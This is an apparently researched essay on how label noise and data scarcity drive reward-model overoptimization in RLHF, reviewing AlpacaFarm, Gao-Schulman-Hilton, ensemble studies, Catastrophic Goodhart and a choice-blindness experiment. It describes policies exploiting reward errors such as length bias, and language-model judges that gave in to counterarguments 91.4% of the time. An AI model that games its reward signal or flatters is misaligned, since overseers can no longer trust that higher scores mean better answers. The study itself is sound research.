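A larger uncertainty is that the paper's plot doesn't show which annotators the researchers used to test the flip rates. They most likely used the pool, because the test was meant to choose a flip rate for it. If they used the single GPT-4 prompt instead, flipping 17.5% of its labels would produce a disagreement of only about 0.30, below the human level, and we could conclude nothing about people from the absence of a fall. With the higher figure for GPT-4's inconsistency from *AlpacaEval*, the disagreement would be 0.36, which again matches the crowdworkers.

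Some evidence conflicts with this. By the same calculation, the GPT-4 prompt with 25% flips had a disagreement of about 0.38, and its win rate seemed to fall. The pool with 17.5% flips had about the same disagreement, but its win rate did not fall. Either total disagreement doesn't determine whether overoptimization occurs, or the experiments aren't precise enough to locate the threshold. The second is quite likely, because each flip rate had only one reward model, and a different random sample of flips could have moved the peak. Dubois and colleagues describe the effect as approximately increasing with the flip rate, so 17.5% flips may have weakened the gains from a larger n without reversing them.

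If human-level random noise isn't enough, something else about the human labels must have contributed. It may be where the errors fall, since people's errors cluster on hard comparisons and AlpacaFarm's flips don't. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, instead models the chance of a flip as depending on the particular comparison. Stable differences between crowdworkers could also have contributed. AlpacaFarm's flips might also reproduce overoptimization for a reason unrelated to human inconsistency, since they leave the reward model with less usable information from the same 10,000 labels.

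### Similar curves from different behavior

The human and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the models' answer lengths changed differently. Before preference training, answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, PPO increased the average to 683 characters after 40 steps, but it then fell to 624 after 80 steps and 496 after 200. With noisy simulated labels, the average was 638 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80.

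PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps with both human and simulated labels. Over this period, answers were already getting shorter with human labels, but with simulated labels they had become much longer by the end. Increasing length alone therefore can't explain the later decline with human labels. Crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, so the shortening may have contributed to that decline.

Longer answers weren't necessarily more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model replied in one sentence that the German people did. After PPO on human labels, it wrote a short history of the city that described Otto von Bismarck as its mayor. After PPO on noisy simulated labels, it wrote an even longer history, in which the Romans conquered Berlin and renamed it "Berlinium".

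### When the judge also wrote the labels

In the GPT-4 experiment, GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the trained models. If GPT-4 likes something that people don't, a model that learned to provide it would earn a higher win rate from GPT-4 while its answers got worse for people. The rising curve therefore shows that the reward model kept predicting GPT-4's preferences well under strong optimization, but not that the answers kept improving by human standards.

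The other experiments have a similar problem, since crowdworkers judged models trained on crowdworkers' labels and the pool judged models trained on the pool's labels. None of these experiments could detect a flaw that both labelers and judges missed. In this design, a falling win rate means that the reward model stopped predicting the preferences of the kind of annotator it had learned from. Label noise should make that more likely, so the design is well suited to finding an effect of noise but not of shared bias.

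Dubois and colleagues had people judge two of the models trained on simulated labels. One was the best PPO model from the noisy simulator, trained for 40 steps, and the other was a comparable model trained on GPT-4's labels for 30 steps.

| Model | Labels used for training | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Human | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | Human | 51% |
| PPO, 30 steps | One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
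| Starting model | None | 44% |
| PPO, 40 steps | Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 43% |

The simulated judges gave the noisy simulator's model a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 36.7% for the starting model, but human judges saw no improvement. If people had judged the whole training run, they might have found that the model peaked before step 40 or that it never improved.

In human evaluation, the model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 7 points higher than the one trained on the noisy simulator's labels, a gap of almost three standard errors. AlpacaFarm describes this as a tradeoff between faithfulness and performance, because the simulator that better reproduces human overoptimization also trains worse models. It recommends the noisy simulator for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use directly.

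To compare methods, the simulator only has to rank them in the same order as human data would, because researchers will retrain the winner on human labels. The noisy simulator did this well, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results across 11 systems, or 0.94 when the researchers left out the systems they hadn't trained. But to train a model for direct use, the simulator's labels have to reflect what people want.

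The 7-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the flips alone, because the two sets of labels differ in other ways. Eight of the pool's 13 annotators used ChatGPT or Davinci003, which are weaker judges than GPT-4. With essentially the same prompt, *AlpacaEval* found that ChatGPT agreed with the human majority 57.3% of the time and Davinci003 64.1%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. To isolate the effect of the flips, people would have to judge models trained on the same annotators' labels with and without the flips.

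People also judged the GPT-4-trained model at only one point in its training, after 30 steps. Its 50% win rate shows that GPT-4's labels were useful at that point. GPT-4 continued to prefer the more heavily optimized models, but only human judgments of those models could show whether they had escaped overoptimization.

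## Experiments with and without label noise

Overoptimization can occur without label noise, as OpenAI researchers showed the year before AlpacaFarm using noise-free labels. In AlpacaFarm, however, win rates with simulated labels fell only when the researchers had randomly flipped enough of the labels. It is hard to say why the flips had this effect, because they made the labels contradict each other but also reduced the information in them. Reward models can overoptimize more when they have less data, even if the data are clean.

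### Overoptimization from noiseless labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided label noise by replacing the human annotators with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of answers from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and the answer with the higher score always won, so the labels contained no disagreements or circular preferences. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When the researchers optimized against them, the gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning.

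Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold score over that model. The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning then closely follow

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own α, which controls the initial rise, and β, which controls how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at 4 nats and is back to its starting level at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results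 up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimizing against them reduced quality less.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Single questions therefore don't always follow the average curve, and the gold model's scores are sometimes odd.

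Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the amount of data. With fewer comparisons, the gold scores were lower and the proxies overoptimized more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on new comparisons. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

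Overoptimization therefore doesn't require noisy labels, and having too few clean labels makes it worse. The experiment didn't measure the effect of label noise. The researchers tried picking the winner of each comparison at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but the results were noisier, so they went back to fixed labels.

### Adding flips to the same design

Coste and colleagues repeated this experiment with openly available models, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm's creators had trained on human preferences, and most of their proxies had 44 million parameters. As calculated earlier, flipping 25% of labels simulates more disagreement than the 25% disagreement rate that the paper cites.

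Coste and colleagues had the budget for best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. In this range, some proxies trained on clean labels overoptimized, but the effect was hard to see. They therefore used the flipped labels to reproduce the earlier best-of-n curves, because these made the fall more visible. If a similar experiment shows no fall, the reason may only be that n was too small. AlpacaFarm stopped at n = 1,024, or 5.9 nats, so its win rates with unflipped labels might also have fallen at larger n.

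The paper is mainly about ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, each with different random starting values for the output layer and a different order of examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. With best-of-n, the lowest score and the penalized average prevented overoptimization with both clean and flipped labels, while the plain average prevented it only with clean ones.

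An average can still be too high if one of the five models greatly overrates an answer. With flipped labels, the models disagreed much more from the start, so such errors were more likely. All five had also learned from the same wrong labels, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all share.

Coste and colleagues report that ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Ensembles may help less under noise than the 75% figure suggests. The penalized average beat single reward models on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and 58.2% with flipped ones, so much of the difference in percentage gains probably comes from the single models' lower scores when labels are flipped.

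### Varying noise and data together

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data as well as the noise. They first give a simple example of overoptimization that involves no labels at all. Suppose a proxy scores answers evenly between 0 and 1, and the true quality of an answer with score x is proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$. Quality then rises with the score until x = 12/13 and falls to zero at the top, so the proxy is wrong only about the order of the top 8% of answers. If the best possible quality is 1, expected quality is

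| n | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 or 13 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

When n is small, best-of-n mostly avoids bad answers, which the proxy scores low, but as n gets large it nearly always picks from the small group of answers that the proxy ranks in reverse order.

For their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues and trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons. For each size, they made one dataset with clean labels and one with 25% of the labels flipped, and trained four proxies on each dataset, 32 in all. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 stored answers each.

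True quality rose and then fell in some runs with clean labels, at both 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons, which confirms that label noise isn't necessary for this pattern. Flipping labels made the fall worse when the amount of data, the gold model and the range of n stayed the same. The pattern was also clearer with less data.

More data did not always help, however. In some runs, true quality declined as soon as n rose above 1. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that errors may appear earlier in proxies trained on more data, so quality never rises before it falls. A researcher who counted only curves with a peak would then record less overoptimization, although the result is worse. In other runs with flipped labels, at 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, quality fell or stayed flat and then improved at large n, a pattern Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".

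Khalaf and colleagues describe these patterns without counting how often each occurred, so the size of the noise effect is unclear. They also drew the training comparisons from the same collection of prompts and answers they used for testing, and new prompts might have exposed more errors.

### The height of the peak

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons M, using a larger range of data sizes. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons.

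For the noisy version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model instead of flipping labels at a fixed rate, so most errors fell on close pairs. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. Two annotators who labeled this way would agree on between 55% and 66% of comparisons, depending on how strongly the errors cluster on close pairs. These labels are noisier than most human preference data, though Anthropic's figure of 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers is in the same range.

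The team kept the starting model, the order of comparisons and the test answers the same for both kinds of labels. It trained ten proxies for each setting, with M between 600 and 300,000, and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192. In every setting, the highest gold score that each proxy reached followed

$$R_{\max} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}.$$

Raising M from 600 to 300,000 gives 500 times as much data but increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Using log M instead of its square root did slightly better on the noisy data, at 95.4%, but ten points are too few to distinguish the two. Formulas proportional to M or $\sqrt{M}$ fit far worse. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxies, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula explained 98.9% of the variation without noise and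 96.3% with it.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such answers is better than average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. A dataset of M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and only a share p of them is relevant to a given prompt. If K is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use, the average gain can't exceed

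$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A KL divergence much above log(pM) is therefore wasted, because the data contain too little information to make use of it. Label noise doesn't change this upper limit, because it doesn't add answers to the dataset. A good method can still come within a constant factor of the limit, because random errors largely cancel out in an answer's share of wins if it is compared with many others. With more noise, this takes more comparisons, which may be why the noisy results fit the curve less tightly.

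The theory explains how far quality can rise, but not why it later falls. It assumes an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected quality given the labels. The answers this proxy selects are, on average, exactly as good as their scores. Optimizing harder against it might stop improving answers but would not make them worse, even with noisy labels. Quality falls only if the proxy overrates the answers it selects, as real reward models do.

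The experiments also measured the height of the peak but not the drop after it. If a curve was still rising at n = 8,192, its last value counted as the peak. The results therefore show that noise preserves the relationship between data and peak quality, but they don't show whether noise makes the drop steeper. Changing M changed the number of prompts and training steps as well as the number of labels. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed a single training step.

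### What a noisy label is worth

In AlpacaFarm, the flips may have caused the fall simply by leaving the reward model with too little information. A rough rule is that n labels with a flip rate f are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2f)^2$$

clean labels. With 25% flips, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 labels would be worth only 2,500.

The square arises because random variation in the vote share shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. Suppose many people vote on one pair and slightly more than half prefer answer A. Flipping votes at rate f multiplies A's margin by 1 − 2f but leaves the random variation about the same. At 25% flips the margin is halved, so detecting it equally reliably takes four times as many votes.

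AlpacaFarm replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, which left 5,000 genuine ones. The result is lower than 5,000 because the random labels can't be identified and discarded during training, so they also make the genuine labels less informative.

| Flip rate | Share of information left | Clean labels that match 10,000 flipped ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6,400 |
| 17.5% | 42% | 4,225 |
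| 25% | 25% | 2,500 |
| 35% | 9% | 900 |
| 45% | 1% | 100 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a formal basis for the rule. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a policy with k parameters, they proved that the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most of the order of

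$$\frac{1}{1-2f}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

To keep this bound the same when labels are noisy, n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f)². A different bound in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) implies the same factor, apart from a logarithm. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) had already shown more generally that if a known kind of corruption can be mathematically undone, errors still shrink in proportion to 1/√(number of labels), though they start higher.

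These results come with conditions that ordinary reward models don't meet. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the policy depends on its parameters in a simple way, as if only the last layer of a language model were trainable, and that the starting model produces a sufficient variety of answers. They also assume a known flip rate and use it to correct the loss. If L is the usual loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

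$$\frac{(1-f)L - fL'}{1-2f}.$$

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the clean label. In experiments, the corrected version of DPO held up better under noise than ordinary DPO. The correction can't add information to the labels, so ordinary DPO must have failed to use some of the information they contained. So in practice, 10,000 noisy labels could be less useful than 2,500 clean ones.

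The rule is also most accurate for pairs that would split people almost evenly. A noiseless label from a gold model settles a comparison, while a label that is wrong 25% of the time carries only 19% as much information in bits. 10,000 such labels therefore carry about as much information as 1,900 noiseless ones.

The rule also assumes that labels flip at random, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that real disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. If errors cluster on close pairs, the clear pairs keep most of their information and the dataset is more informative than the rule predicts. The rule doesn't apply to errors that consistently favor a certain kind of answer, because more labels don't remove them.

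For random flips, though, there is good reason to expect that scarcity of data is the main problem. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that with certain loss functions, the reward model that best fits the noisy labels also best fits the clean ones, as long as the flip rate is below one half and doesn't depend on the content of the answers. With these losses and unlimited data, such flips would do no harm. The usual logistic loss is not one of these functions, so it lacks this guarantee.

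AlpacaFarm's results fit this account. Based on the error rates calculated earlier, 10,000 labels are worth about 2,300 error-free ones if they come from crowdworkers, 3,600 if they come from the simulated pool without flips, and 900 if they come from the pool with 25% flips. Win rates fell with the crowdworkers' labels and the flipped labels, but not with the pool's unflipped ones. In error-free labels, the two sets where win rates fell are also close to or below the 2,000 comparisons that proxies needed to beat guessing in OpenAI's experiment, although that threshold may not apply to AlpacaFarm's models.

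But the results fit the noise account just as well. Every AlpacaFarm run used 10,000 labels, so the effective number of labels went down whenever the error rate went up. If scarcity caused the fall, a developer with noisy annotators could prevent it by collecting about four times as many labels, but that might not be enough if contradictory labels do harm beyond reducing the effective number.

### Lower performance without a measured fall

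Several other studies add noise to preference data and measure how much worse the result gets. They are often relevant to how useful a noisy label is, but most don't increase optimization step by step, so they can't show whether quality rises and then falls.

The 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler is the most systematic of these experiments. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of Reddit summaries and chatbot answers, added errors at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a smaller language model with DPO. They compared three kinds of error: random flips that affected all pairs equally, errors that were more likely on close pairs, and errors produced by adding random noise to the gold scores before comparing them.

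The gold model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons. At the same error rate, the three kinds of error reduced performance about equally, which suggests that the clustering of errors on close pairs matters less than one might expect, at least for final performance.

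Loss of information could explain why the damage accelerates. Raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 30% cuts the effective number of labels by a factor of 2.25, whereas raising it from 35% to 45% cuts it by a factor of 9. It could also explain why training still worked at 45%. The researchers made four pairs per prompt, and the summarization data had about 93,000 training prompts. If they used all of them, the 1% of the information left at 45% would still equal about 3,700 clean labels.

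Other work measures only the reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the labels with arbitrary ones, the same share as in AlpacaFarm, which lowered average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. The model remained well above chance, but RewardBench uses fixed answer pairs, so it doesn't test the unusual answers that strong optimization produces.

*Aligning to Illusions* shows that an accuracy check can easily miss the effect of label noise. When the researchers swapped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at 16% swapped labels for one reward model and at 33% for a larger one. The correlation between score and length also rose with noise, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with completely random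 ones.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), which studied agents in control tasks instead of language models, suggests that noise can do more than reduce the amount of information. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean ones on the kind of behavior that appeared in the training data, but further from it on the behavior that reinforcement learning produced. More preference data also seemed to make the results worse when the labels were noisy, although it should have helped if noise only made data scarcer.

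### An experiment that would separate noise from scarcity

To find out which account is right, researchers would have to compare noisy labels with a smaller set of clean labels that contains the same amount of information. They could make this comparison for AlpacaFarm's 10,000 labels.

| Comparisons | Labels for each | Flip rate | Effective number of labels | Prediction if only information matters |
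|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0% | 10,000 | Little or no fall |
| 10,000 | 1 | 25% | 2,500 | Same fall as with 2,500 clean labels |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0% | 2,500 | Clear fall |
| 2,500 | 4 | 25% | 2,500 | Same fall as with 2,500 clean labels |
| 40,000 | 1 | 25% | 10,000 | Same curve as with 10,000 clean labels |

If 10,000 flipped labels produced a clearly deeper or earlier fall than 2,500 clean ones, noise would have an effect of its own. If 40,000 flipped labels still produced a fall but 10,000 clean ones did not, collecting more labels would not fully solve the problem.

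The second and third rows differ in the variety of answers as well as in noise. Ten thousand comparisons can contain up to 20,000 different answers, while 2,500 can contain at most 5,000. A reward model trained on more varied answers might be less prone to overoptimization, which could hide some of the damage from the flipped labels. To keep the answers the same, the fourth row uses the same 2,500 pairs, each labeled four times with independent flips.

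All the runs would need the same gold model, reward model size, test prompts and range of n, which should extend well beyond AlpacaFarm's 1,024. The judge should be free of flips. Best-of-n is a better method here than PPO because it depends only on the order of the scores. With PPO, noisy labels would shrink the score differences and so change the effect of the KL penalty. Each row would need many reward models, each with new random flips or a new random selection of comparisons, because one unlucky sample can move the peak.

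One pass through 2,500 labels takes a quarter as many training steps as one pass through 10,000, so the researchers should test the smaller set with one pass and with four. The effective number of labels is only approximate, so they should also try clean sets of perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 labels to see which best matches the noisy curve.

Khalaf and colleagues have already trained reward models that come close to this design. By the rule, their 80,000 flipped labels are equivalent to 20,000 clean ones, and they trained four proxies on each of those sets. Their 46,000 flipped labels are equivalent to 11,500 clean ones, close to their set of 10,000. They used the same gold model, test prompts and range of n throughout. They didn't make these comparisons, and their descriptions of individual runs are inconclusive. Some proxies trained on 20,000 clean labels produced a curve that rose and then fell,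 while at least one trained on 80,000 flipped labels produced a flat or falling curve that later recovered. Averaging the existing curves over the four proxies in each set would give a first answer without any new training.

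## How noisy labels make a reward model easier to exploit

A wrong label can affect the trained model only through the scores the reward model learns. Random label errors make those scores less accurate, and optimization then favors answers whose scores are too high. If the scoring errors were unrelated to the answers, this would usually slow the improvement in quality without reversing it. A lasting fall in quality requires errors that are very large or that grow as optimization moves away from the training data. Noisy labels could contribute to this growth by making the reward model rely more on simple cues such as length.

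### From a wrong label to a fixed error

An annotator who misreads an answer makes that mistake once. A reward model that learns from the mistake repeats it, because it gives the same answer the same score every time. If a share $\rho$ of the labels for some kind of input are wrong, the expected training loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{correct}} + \rho\,L_{\text{wrong}},$$

as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* shows. Training therefore always pulls the scores partly toward the wrong labels. With enough data and $\rho$ below one half, the correct labels outweigh them.

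Suppose there are 1,000 stylistic quirks that each make an answer worse, and each quirk appears in five comparisons. If annotators pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, most of the five labels will favor the quirk for about 58 of the 1,000 quirks. With 15 comparisons per quirk, that number falls to about four. A real reward model averages out mistakes in a similar way, though it doesn't count votes quirk by quirk.

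The remaining four errors matter more than their number suggests because optimization tries many answers and keeps the ones with the highest scores, rather than encountering errors at random. If people judged every answer afresh, their random mistakes would fall on different answers each time, and the policy would have no consistent error to exploit. Reward models trained separately also make partly different errors, which is why ensembles can help.

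Some of this damage reaches the final language model. The optimal transport study trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels and used them for reinforcement learning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, discarding suspicious labels raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. The paper attributes the lower scores to reward hacking, but it compared only the final models, so the cause could instead be a less informative reward.

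### Independent errors slow the gain

Gao and colleagues worked out what happens in the simplest case. Let X be an answer's true quality and Z the reward model's error, so that the score is $\hat{X} = X + Z$. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

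The fraction at the end is the share of each additional point of score that reflects real quality. It is one half when quality and error have equal variances. The table applies this to best-of-n sampling, where quality and error each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| n | Score of the selected answer | Its true quality | True quality if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
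| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between score and quality keeps widening, so the score becomes more misleading, but quality never falls. If noisier labels tripled the variance of the error, the fraction would drop to one quarter. Quality would still rise with n, but at n = 1,000 it would be 1.62 instead of 2.29.

Z is the error in the learned score, which exists even when the labels are perfect because the reward model has limited capacity and data. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels and still saw quality fall, so they concluded that their reward models had errors that didn't come from label noise. In their formulas for the overoptimization curve, α controls the initial rise and β bends the curve down. They connect α with independent error and attribute β mostly to answers unlike the training data.

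### Rare but very large errors

Errors that are independent of quality can make average quality fall if a few of them are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If such an error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to its starting level, because nearly every top score then comes from a huge error. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit.

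For example, suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a glitch. The glitch adds a bonus that varies widely, is unrelated to quality and is much larger than any real difference in quality. With quality distributed as in the table, best-of-n reaches an average quality of 1.52 at n = 10 and 2.27 at n = 100. At n = 1,000, most sets of answers contain a glitch and average quality drops to 1.19. At n = 10,000, it is almost exactly 0, no better than picking an answer at random.

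However, independent error can't push average quality below its starting level. A better answer is always at least as likely to score high as a worse one, so favoring high scores can't favor bad answers on average. The Alignment Forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* compares this outcome to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill completely but does no worse than chance. If quality falls below the starting level, the errors must depend on the answers' quality.

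A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the damage from heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a 10,000-point bonus to a glitched answer that the starting model produces once in a million times. A policy that produces this answer 1% of the time gains about 100 points on average, even if its other answers don't improve, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08 nats.

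Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme. Producing the search's best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 points, while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence.

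The researchers concluded that dependence between error and quality probably explains the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might have found extreme scores. They didn't vary the label noise, so their tests don't show whether noisy labels make extreme errors more common.

### Errors that depend on the answer

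Even errors that aren't extreme can make true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for answers within one standard deviation of the average, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model isn't biased toward any level.

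Without selection, average quality is 0. It rises to 0.74 among answers that score at least 1, but falls to 0.34 among those that score at least 3. Exceptional answers are so rare that nearly all of the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in their own experiments happened mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those in the training data. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. A policy can then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, the researchers saw optimized policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

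This kind of error can occur without noisy labels, but they could make it worse by weakening the evidence for all but the simplest patterns. A study of choice blindness provides some evidence that they do.

### The choice-blindness study

Choice blindness occurs when people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for one they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wenbin Wu tested for it in preference comparisons. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. After some comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only the answer they had supposedly selected. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected.

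Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that connected the name with Venus. The rejected explanation called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". When the page showed the rejected explanation in place of the chosen one, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

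Not everyone who missed a swap adopted the other answer. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation described the answer the person had originally chosen. In 42 it described the swapped one, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without mentioning it, since nine who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a later questionnaire.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend an answer they have just rejected, so asking annotators for reasons is a poor check on their labels. The 91% failure rate doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because participants had already recorded their choices and the page didn't let them see the two answers side by side. A more direct sign of noise is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of comparisons. If both groups erred equally often, each mislabeled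 about 33% of comparisons.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. Nine of them almost always objected when falsely told they had picked the other answer. But when the experimenter correctly stated their choice and argued for the other answer, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

For the reward model experiment, Wu randomly swapped up to 50% of the labels in the helpful-harmless training data, which contains 160,800 comparisons. He trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on 8,552 comparisons whose labels were unchanged. The table shows results for the smaller model.

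| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy held up partly because the dataset is large. With 30% of its labels swapped, it still carries about as much information as 26,000 clean labels. Errors in the test labels also hide some of the drop in accuracy. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, a two-point loss in true accuracy is measured as a one-point loss.

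Score gaps shrank much faster than accuracy did, but smaller gaps alone don't make a reward model easier to exploit, because they can leave the ranking unchanged.

Changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one point, but it ranked 11% of pairs in the opposite order from when it was trained on clean labels. With 30% swapped, it reversed 20% of pairs. Some of these reversals would probably occur between any two training runs.

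The ranking also followed length more closely as noise increased, with the correlation rising from 0.16 for clean labels to 0.29 at 30% noise. Wu's summary gives 0.39 for completely random labels (50% noise), but that is a rank correlation and can't be compared with the 0.16. The ordinary correlation at 50% is 0.15, because the scores had shrunk almost to zero. Random labels contain no information, so any preference for length at that noise level must come from the pretrained model or from chance.

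Swapping all of the closest 30% of pairs did much more damage than swapping the clearest 30%. The smaller model reversed 40% of its verdicts after the first swap and 23% after the second. This seems to conflict with Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that errors on close pairs do about as much damage as random ones. But Wu reversed every close pair, which creates a consistent pattern that a model can learn, whereas undecided annotators would get about half right.

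Finally, Wu used the reward models for best-of-n sampling with n up to 64, and judged the results with the reward model trained on clean labels. As the noise increased, the measured gain in quality shrank from 0.335 to about zero, while every reward model's own score kept rising with n. Wu reports no drop below the starting quality. Independent error would produce this result, but the test was poorly suited to detecting other kinds of error. Best-of-64 corresponds to only about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, and the judge was trained on the same data and also favored longer answers. If longer answers had become worse by human standards, the judge's scores might not have shown it.

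### How leaning on length could cause a fall

A reward model could plausibly fall back on length as a cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs in which one answer had extra features such as redundant phrases, and traced the models' excessive reliance on length and style to patterns in their training data.

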